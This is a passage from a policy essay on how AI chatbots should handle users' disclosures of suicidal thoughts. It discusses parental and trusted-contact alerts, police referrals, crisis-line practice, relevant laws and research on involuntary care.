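OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025, before Trusted Contact. A parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that alerts are then on by default. If the software detects a serious self-harm concern and trained reviewers agree, the parent receives a notice and links to advice. As with Trusted Contact, the parent can't read the conversations.

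Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. OpenAI describes warning adults before a reviewer reads a conversation, but it doesn't describe doing this for teenagers.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and argues that this is better than staying silent. That may be right for a first alert, but a parent who gets several false alarms may become less worried, or may start searching the teenager's phone, and the teenager may then switch to another app.

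The alerts may also come late. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported at launch that parents could expect them hours after the conversation. OpenAI later gave a goal of reviewing cases in under an hour in its description of Trusted Contact.

Parents stop receiving the alerts and can no longer manage the account when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18. If a teenager has talked to ChatGPT about self-harm since 16, it would then have no one to notify unless the teenager had set up a trusted contact. OpenAI tells both the parent and the teenager about the change, which would be a good time to suggest setting one up.

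Other developers have followed. In July 2026, Meta announced in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* that it would alert parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager discussed suicide or self-harm with its chatbot, Meta AI. The system includes human review, according to *Meta AI will bring parents into the loop when teens mention self-harm* (Mangalam, 2026).

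Bell (2026), in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, reports that Meta extended another kind of alert to Facebook in October. It is triggered by repeated searches, and is the closest existing feature to an alert for persistent disclosure. Repetition is a sensible reason to alert a parent who is unaware of the behaviour, but further alerts are less useful once the parent knows, because they give little information about whether the teen is at greater risk tonight.

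*Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that Gemini had no such alert for parents in early November, but that code in its app suggested Google was building one. Anthropic's crisis banner leaves it to the user to make contact.

These alerts reach only families who have set up the right tools. They are least likely to reach parents who don't know their teenager uses a chatbot.

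### Do the companies call the police?

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not currently referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. It doesn't appear to have announced a change for adults since.

The company set a different rule for minors three weeks later. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who had suicidal ideation. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. When parental alerts launched later that month, the company was still working out how and when to contact the authorities.

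OpenAI has since become more willing to call the police about violence towards other people. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, explained the change in a letter to the Canadian government after an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025, after its software flagged the account and a human reviewed it, but didn't tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. Under its new criteria, a user no longer has to mention a target, means and time for OpenAI to refer them to the police. O'Leary said the company would now report the attacker's account.

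That case wasn't about self-harm, but it shows that having a human reviewer doesn't settle where the threshold should be. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 2026) confirmed that OpenAI notifies police about imminent and credible risks to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it described crisis resources, encouragement to contact people they trust, and advice to seek emergency help in the most serious cases. It also described alerts to the parents of linked teenagers and said the trusted contact feature for adults was coming, but it didn't mention telling the police about self-harm.

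Meta said in July 2026 that it was building ways to alert first responders if someone appeared to be at imminent risk of suicide. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) describes these features as tools for teenagers, so it is unclear whether adults will have them.

Any such system needs to know where the person is. O'Leary promised to direct people to local helplines "when a user's location is known", which implies that sometimes it isn't. A rough location is enough to choose a helpline but not to send an ambulance. In an emergency, the chatbot should encourage the person to call emergency services or ask someone nearby to call, because either can give the address.

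### What the law requires

The main US laws on companion chatbots require companies to refer users to crisis services, but not to check whether the person used the referral, have a human read the conversation or contact anyone else. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires developers to have a protocol for suicidal ideation and self-harm that includes these referrals. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a referral and reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm.

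Peart and colleagues criticise both laws for covering only expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, which leaves out distress that emerges indirectly. The laws also contain little about repeated disclosures. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. A chatbot that gave Owen the same crisis line number every Sunday for a year would add 52 referrals to that total, even if he never called. It would be more useful to know how many people who received several referrals eventually reached a human.

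Illinois took a different approach in August 2025, when it barred companies from offering therapy by AI. The law restricts what a product may do but doesn't specify whom a general assistant should involve when a user is in danger. In the UK, the Online Safety Act applies to some generative AI services, but general-purpose assistants have mostly fallen outside its definitions. Closing that gap would require companies to deal with content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm, which is different from requiring them to bring in a human.

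A company that does everything these laws require could therefore still leave Owen with a phone number and nobody who knows.

### Triggers for someone whose thoughts are constant

Alerting a contact at every mention of suicide is nearly useless when someone mentions it most evenings. In the earlier invented example, a person talked to a chatbot on 1,000 evenings and was in acute danger on five of them. The contact would receive 755 notices, five of them on dangerous evenings. If alerts were sent only when the person described a specific plan, the contact would receive 13, three of them on dangerous evenings. The contact could take 13 notices seriously, but would hear nothing on the other two dangerous evenings.

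It is better to bring in a human when the person's usual state changes, or when they make one of the few statements that call for urgent help no matter how often they are repeated. The following proposal applies the distinction between acute and broader warning signs to Owen. Nobody has tested these thresholds in a chatbot.

| What happens | What the chatbot does | Who else should know |
|---|---|---|
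| His usual Sunday thoughts, with no plan or intent | Asks the short safety question and carries on talking | Nobody new tonight, but it keeps working towards his brother or GP |
| He has injured himself without wanting to die | Asks whether he needs medical care | Medical staff if he does, and his GP if he agrees |
| Three bad nights' sleep, or Beth has left | Asks the full safety questions and who could be with him | Someone he chooses, today |
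| He describes a plan but says he won't act on it | Asks what has changed, offers to connect him to a crisis line, and helps him make his surroundings safer | A crisis counsellor and his chosen contact, today |
| He intends to act soon, or has seriously hurt himself | Urges him to call emergency services and get someone to stay with him | Emergency services, and his contact if he has agreed to notices |
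| He says he might act tonight, then stops replying | Sends one short message with the emergency number | His contact, if he has agreed to notices |

The last row needs care because people stop replying for many reasons. Owen may have closed the app to phone his brother. His silence is a reason to hurry the review if he has said he might act tonight, but it shouldn't trigger anything after an ordinary Sunday conversation.

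Months of suicidal thoughts that nobody else knows about are a serious problem, but a late-night alert would not solve it. Owen needs an appointment, and someone in his life who knows why he needs it. The chatbot can spend several calm conversations helping him get both.

If a contact receives a notice, the chatbot should ask Owen the next day whether they spoke and what would have helped. It shouldn't send another notice the following week just because he still has the same thoughts. But a recent notice shouldn't stop it from sending another if he is in more danger than before.

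OpenAI describes the same threshold for every user of Trusted Contact. People with long-lasting thoughts of self-harm would be better served by a threshold they had helped to set. Priya and Anjali could agree that Anjali wants to know if Priya makes a plan or can't promise herself she'll get through the night, but not after every bad shift. They could also agree on what Anjali will do, such as phoning first and driving over if nobody answers. An emergency would still be treated as one whatever they had agreed, but Anjali would know that a message meant something out of the ordinary, and Priya would know to expect her.

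## When may a system act against the person's wishes?

Priya and Anjali agreed in advance when Anjali should hear that something is wrong, but Owen hasn't agreed to anything. Suppose he tells the chatbot that he has chosen a date, refuses to call anyone, and says he will never use it again if it tells his family. The company could still try to send someone. Whether it should do so depends on how unwanted help affects people and how much weight a suicidal person's refusal deserves.

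### The Rottenberg family's argument

Laura Reiley's daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, told ChatGPT what she hid from her family and therapist. Reiley thinks a chatbot shouldn't keep such a secret. She told RTÉ that when someone goes beyond suicidal thoughts and names a day, a mechanism should alert the authorities. Futurism's *Matter of Life and Death* quotes an essay in which she contrasts chatbots with therapists, whose confidentiality has limits.

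In *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), the social worker Stacey Freedenthal replied that it was unfair to blame ChatGPT for Rottenberg's secrecy. At 25, long before chatbots, Freedenthal had hidden her own suicidal thoughts from her parents. She predicted that far fewer suicidal people would confide in ChatGPT if it began notifying others, and argued that talking to a chatbot that responds well is better than being alone with the thoughts. She did object to ChatGPT helping Rottenberg with a suicide note.

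Rottenberg's therapist was free to break confidentiality but never learned of a reason to. A duty to alert others applies only to what people disclose. Rottenberg did disclose to ChatGPT, so her mother, Reiley, can fairly say that such a duty might have mattered in this case. But nobody can know whether Rottenberg would have written the same things if ChatGPT had been under that duty.

### The case for stepping in

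One can defend intervention without claiming that the company knows better than Owen how he should live. John Stuart Mill opposed nearly all interference with adults for their own good, but he accepted stopping someone from walking into a danger they didn't know about, because they don't want the harm. The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into soft paternalism, which allows a brief intervention to find out whether a dangerous choice is voluntary. On this view, an unwanted visit gives Owen a chance to decide once he is thinking clearly.

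The evidence on suicidal crises supports this argument. Many crises are short, as Deisenhammer's interviews showed, and most people who survive one do not later die by suicide. David Owens and colleagues (2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had self-harmed, with or without suicidal intent. About 2% had died by suicide after a year, and about 7% after more than nine years. In a Finnish study that followed 100 hospital patients for 37 years, 13% died by suicide.

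In a 1978 study, Richard Seiden traced 515 people in California whom others had stopped from attempting suicide. After an average of more than 26 years, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Some may have survived because of care they received, and a physical rescue is very different from an alert sent by a company. But the results are hard to reconcile with the belief that someone who is stopped will keep trying until they die.

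A crisis can also impair a person's ability to decide. Under England's Mental Capacity Act, people lack capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind prevents them from understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it or communicating a choice. Someone with severe depression may understand that treatment often works but be unable to weigh that fact because they are certain nothing will help them.

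Suicidal thoughts don't prove that a person lacks the capacity to make decisions about treatment, though. Paul Lepping and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of psychiatric patients and found that about 45% lacked this capacity, so more than half had it. Clinicians assess capacity by talking with the patient about the decision. A chatbot could ask similar questions, but it can't examine the person. A company shouldn't treat every refusal of help as evidence that the person lacks capacity.

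### The case for holding back

Adults may refuse treatment that would save their lives, and they don't lose all authority over their affairs by having suicidal thoughts. Overruling them also takes control away from people who may already feel they have very little. In the interview study *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness*, one woman feared that after she told her GP, she couldn't "decide who gets to know".

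Someone could hold this view even if forced help always worked. Most critics of intervention also argue on practical grounds that it can harm the people it is meant to protect, and that the prospect of it stops people from talking.

### Does involuntary hospital care protect people?

The effect of involuntary care is difficult to measure because doctors hospitalise the people they are most worried about. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) used the fact that some doctors hospitalise far more readily than others. In emergency departments in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, doctors generally took the next case on the list, so which doctor a patient saw was largely chance. The study covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65, and 78% led to involuntary hospitalisation. One doctor hospitalised 11% of patients, while 46 doctors hospitalised everyone they evaluated.

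Comparing these doctors' patients shows the effect of hospitalisation on "judgment call" patients, whom some doctors would hospitalise and others wouldn't. They made up about 43% of the total. Hospitalisation raised their probability of dying by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to about 2.1%. It also reduced employment and earnings, and led more people who hadn't recently used a homeless shelter to end up in one, which may help explain the additional deaths.

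This study is the best evidence that forced care can do harm, but it doesn't show that suicides doubled, because many overdoses are accidents. It also isn't evidence about patients whom every doctor would hospitalise, or about people who had been through the process before. Everyone in the study had already reached an emergency department, so the result isn't evidence against a phone call from a worried brother.

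A study of US veterans, led by Eric Ross, found a similar divide between clear and doubtful cases. It covered 196,610 visits by suicidal patients, 71.5% of which led to a psychiatric hospital stay, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Hospitalization following suicide attempt may benefit some*. As van Gelderen and colleagues summarise it, hospitalisation was associated with fewer attempts over the next 12 months if the patient had attempted suicide within the past day. There was no such association for patients who had only suicidal thoughts or whose attempt was two to seven days old. The researchers could adjust only for what was in the records, and the study wasn't specifically about involuntary stays. Still, someone like Owen on a typical Sunday belongs to the group for whom the study found no benefit from hospitalisation.

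Less restrictive care isn't always safer. Van Gelderen's team also describe an English study in which the suicide rate was higher among patients treated at home by crisis teams than among psychiatric inpatients. The two groups may have differed, but some people probably do need the protection of a ward.

### When a crisis line sends help anyway

Crisis lines have faced this dilemma for decades. Under the 988 Lifeline's policy, counsellors must contact emergency services as a last resort if a caller at imminent risk can't or won't act to stay safe, or if an attempt is under way. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) reports figures from the Lifeline's administrator for nearly two million calls. Counsellors judged 66,209 callers to be at imminent risk. They sent emergency services with consent in 25.3% of those cases and without it in 24.8%.

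The second figure is about 1 in 120 of all calls. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because in another 8.4% of imminent-risk cases the responders couldn't find the person, and the records don't show whether the caller had agreed. In a 2007 sample from four centres, the share of calls that led to an emergency response varied widely, from 0.5% to 8.5%, so a caller's chance of an unexpected visit may have depended partly on who answered.

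For *The Problem With 988*, Leigh, Latty and colleagues (2024) collected 210 survey responses and 26 interviews on behalf of Trans Lifeline, a peer support hotline that campaigns against sending help without consent. Participants described police violence, forced medication and lost jobs. One called hotlines to keep long-standing suicidal thoughts from becoming dangerous, but counsellors treated the word "suicide" as an emergency. Nearly 90% of participants did not want contact with emergency services, according to WFYI's *Emergency interventions, lack of consent raised as issues with 988* (2024).

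These accounts show how badly a rescue can go, but not how often that happens. In *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, people described police officers as anything from brutal to kind, and most had good experiences with ambulance crews.

Leigh and colleagues also argue that the Lifeline's figure of about 2% of calls leading to an emergency response is too low. They cite data from 21 states in which crisis centres sent police on an average of 3.6% of calls. But the median state reported 2.0%, and the data included centres outside the 988 network, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the Lifeline's figure is too low.

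Failing to intervene can also harm people. Researchers who listened to calls in 2003 and 2004 found that counsellors had sent emergency services in only 6 of 33 suicide attempts and had started no rescue in 10. Those findings led the Lifeline to write its guidelines for callers at imminent risk. In a later study, counsellors persuaded 30.3% of callers with an attempt in progress to accept emergency help, which suggests that asking for consent is worthwhile even at that stage. None of these studies followed callers to find out whether unwanted rescues saved lives.

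### Do people say less when someone might act?

Many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear the response. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden these thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, mainly involuntary hospitalisation, and nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced.

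*Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Knorr and Ammerman, 2025) provides the closest parallel to a monitored chatbot. Adults with recent suicidal thoughts answered phone surveys three times a day for 30 days, and a moderate score prompted a call from a researcher. Of the 81 who remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) had hidden them or played them down at least once. The most common reason for considering this was not wanting the call, but about half also feared a police check. The researchers had explained that survey answers alone would not bring the police, so a clear explanation may not be enough to reassure people.

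The study had no comparison group without monitoring, and some people would have held back even if they weren't monitored. *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of people who had ever concealed suicidal thoughts from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. The most common reasons were painful feelings about themselves or the disclosure, not fear of what the clinician would do. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* likewise found that embarrassment was the main reason people didn't disclose abuse, depression, sexual assault or suicidal thoughts. A promise of secrecy wouldn't remove that embarrassment, though talking to a machine might reduce it.

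Alerts sent without consent could do more harm than good if they deter enough people from confiding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in serious danger would confide in a chatbot that never sends alerts, and that it persuades 200 of them to involve another person. A chatbot that sends alerts without consent gets help to 60% of those who still confide in it. If 59% stopped confiding, 410 would remain and 246 would get help, which is more than the 200 without alerts. If 70% stopped, only 180 would get help. This calculation leaves out false alarms and treats a police visit as equal to a visit from a brother. It also ignores the possibility that people who stopped confiding might have nobody else to tell.

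### Therapists have duties that companies don't

Therapists have less of a duty to report suicidal patients than many people assume. In the United States, mandatory reporting laws mainly concern the abuse of children and vulnerable adults. Therapists can generally break confidentiality to prevent serious harm to a suicidal patient. They must also take reasonable care, but an extra appointment or a safety plan may be enough. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court declined to hold a psychiatrist liable for not warning a suicidal patient's parents. In the UK, the General Medical Council says doctors should usually respect a competent adult's refusal to let them share information, even if it leaves that adult at risk of death.

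A therapist's discretion rests on training and on knowing the patient, while a company's reviewer has only a flagged conversation to judge from. The therapist can explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session, notice that the patient looks unwell, and arrange to meet tomorrow. A patient who thinks the therapist acted wrongly can complain to a licensing body or sue.

The company may nonetheless have information that no therapist has, and a company holding a record like Rottenberg's seems to have some responsibility. But having the text doesn't give its staff the skill to interpret it or a way to care for the person afterwards.

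A company's motives may conflict with the user's interests. Van Gelderen's team describe how hospitals can admit patients to avoid blame, without a clear benefit to the patient. A company facing lawsuits could send too many alerts for the same reason, while one worried about losing customers could send too few. If companies are to act without a user's consent, they should publish their thresholds for doing so, let outsiders check what happened after each kind of alert, and give users a way to complain.

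### Agreeing in advance

Advance consent avoids part of the conflict because the person decides beforehand when others may step in. The usual comparison is with Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he later begged for release. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed 565 people with bipolar disorder in the UK, and 82% supported documents in which someone asks in advance for treatment that they may refuse when ill. Most of the supporters said that their thinking became distorted during episodes.

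Planning ahead may also reduce forced care. Emma Molyneaux and colleagues (2019) pooled five trials of crisis plans, mostly with people with psychotic or bipolar disorders, and found about 25% fewer compulsory admissions. These plans involved clinicians, so a setting in an app may not have the same benefit.

An agreement also gives the company someone to contact who is gentler than the police or an ambulance crew. Without one, it probably doesn't have Owen's brother's phone number, so acting against Owen's wishes would usually mean sending emergency services. An agreement also removes some uncertainty. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* was holding back from a counsellor because she didn't know what the counsellor would do or what the local reporting laws were. Priya knows who the chatbot will contact and roughly what about.

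It is much less clear what should happen if Priya removes Anjali as her contact in the middle of a crisis. OpenAI lets users of Trusted Contact do this at any time. That respects the person's current wishes, and more people may sign up if they know they can leave. But it also lets someone cancel the arrangement during the kind of crisis it was meant for.

When Priya sets up the feature, the company could let her choose whether removing a contact takes effect immediately or after a day. The delay would need an exception for a contact who has become dangerous, such as a violent former partner. If Priya said that Anjali was no longer safe to tell, the chatbot would remove Anjali at once and ask who else could help. Priya could say this falsely to avoid the delay, but that is still better than sending news of her crisis to someone who might hurt her.

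Consent can also go out of date, so the chatbot should ask every few months whether the arrangement still suits the person. The company still needs a rule for people who never set up an arrangement.

### Teenagers

The case for involving someone else is stronger with children. Parents are legally responsible for them, can arrange care and can make the home safer. Most 13-year-olds are also less able than adults to judge what a crisis will look like next month. OpenAI's separate policy for minors reflects this difference.

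Young people care about confidentiality too. In *Non-disclosing youth*, a survey of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25, about a quarter said they hadn't told a mental health professional about suicidal thoughts partly because they were worried about confidentiality. Carol Ford and colleagues (1997) ran a randomised trial in which 562 American high school students listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% said they would disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. The appointment was imaginary, but the modest difference suggests that most of those who would confide in a doctor would do so without a promise of confidentiality.

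A company should alert a minor's parents at a lower level of risk than it would require to override an adult's wishes, but not at every mention of self-harm. For a 16-year-old who injures herself without wanting to die, the chatbot can help her work out how to tell her mother. If she has a suicide plan, an adult needs to know that day. The chatbot should tell her before it alerts anyone and ask whether home is safe. If a parent is putting her in danger, the alert should go to another responsible adult or to child protection services.

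### Adults with a settled wish to die

Soft paternalism justifies stopping someone long enough to find out what they really want. It offers much less justification for stopping an adult who has decision-making capacity, has thought carefully for years and still wants to die.

A woman with terminal cancer who asks about assisted dying where it is legal may not be in a suicidal crisis. A chatbot can explain the law, ask about her pain and suggest that she talk to her palliative care team. Alerting the police would be cruel and useless. Laws that allow assisted dying require more than the patient's word. Dutch doctors, for example, must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and they must consult an independent colleague. A chatbot can't make that assessment, and it should never help anyone die.

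Long-lasting suicidal thoughts aren't necessarily a settled wish. Owen's, for example, are usually set off by his work email. If he says he will act tonight, nobody reading the conversation can reliably tell whether he has made a considered decision or is having a terrible evening. Defenders of intervention argue that delaying someone whose mind is made up is the safer mistake, because that person can still decide later, whereas a death can't be undone.

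That argument is convincing for one night, but applied every time, it would mean that no adult's refusal ever counted. Repeated police visits also do serious harm. The longer someone has refused help while clearly able to decide, the weaker the case for forcing another intervention. However, a chatbot company will rarely know enough to be confident that a user is in this position.

### What would happen to Owen?

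On most Sundays, all three positions would have the chatbot talk with Owen, check briefly whether anything has changed, and encourage him to tell someone. The positions differ when he is in more danger than usual and refuses help.

| What Owen does | Protection comes first | Consent comes first | Advance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a plan, but says he won't act on it | A reviewer considers alerting someone | The chatbot urges him to involve someone and tells nobody | His brother hears if Owen chose that threshold |
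| Says he will act tonight | The company sends emergency services if it can find him | The chatbot offers to connect him to a crisis line and keeps talking | His brother hears, and can go to him |
| Seriously hurts himself and stops replying | The company sends emergency services | The strictest version does nothing more, but many supporters would make an exception | His brother hears, and can send an ambulance to the right address |
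| Removes his brother as a contact during the crisis | The company alerts his brother anyway | The removal takes effect at once | The company follows the choice Owen made at set-up |

The agreement is the best of these options for someone who will talk to the chatbot for months, because there is plenty of time to make one on a calm day. If Owen never makes one, the company should keep his ordinary disclosures private, including those about self-injury that doesn't need urgent care. It should send emergency help without his consent only if his life appears to be in immediate danger, he won't accept help, and the company has a location responders can use. Crisis lines already follow roughly this rule, although their record shows that people apply it unevenly.

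Owen should know the rule before anyone acts on it. The chatbot could explain it after his first disclosure, once it has established that he is safe that night. He might then decide to say less, which is a real drawback of telling him. But if he found out only when the police knocked on his door, he would have good reason not to tell anyone the next time.
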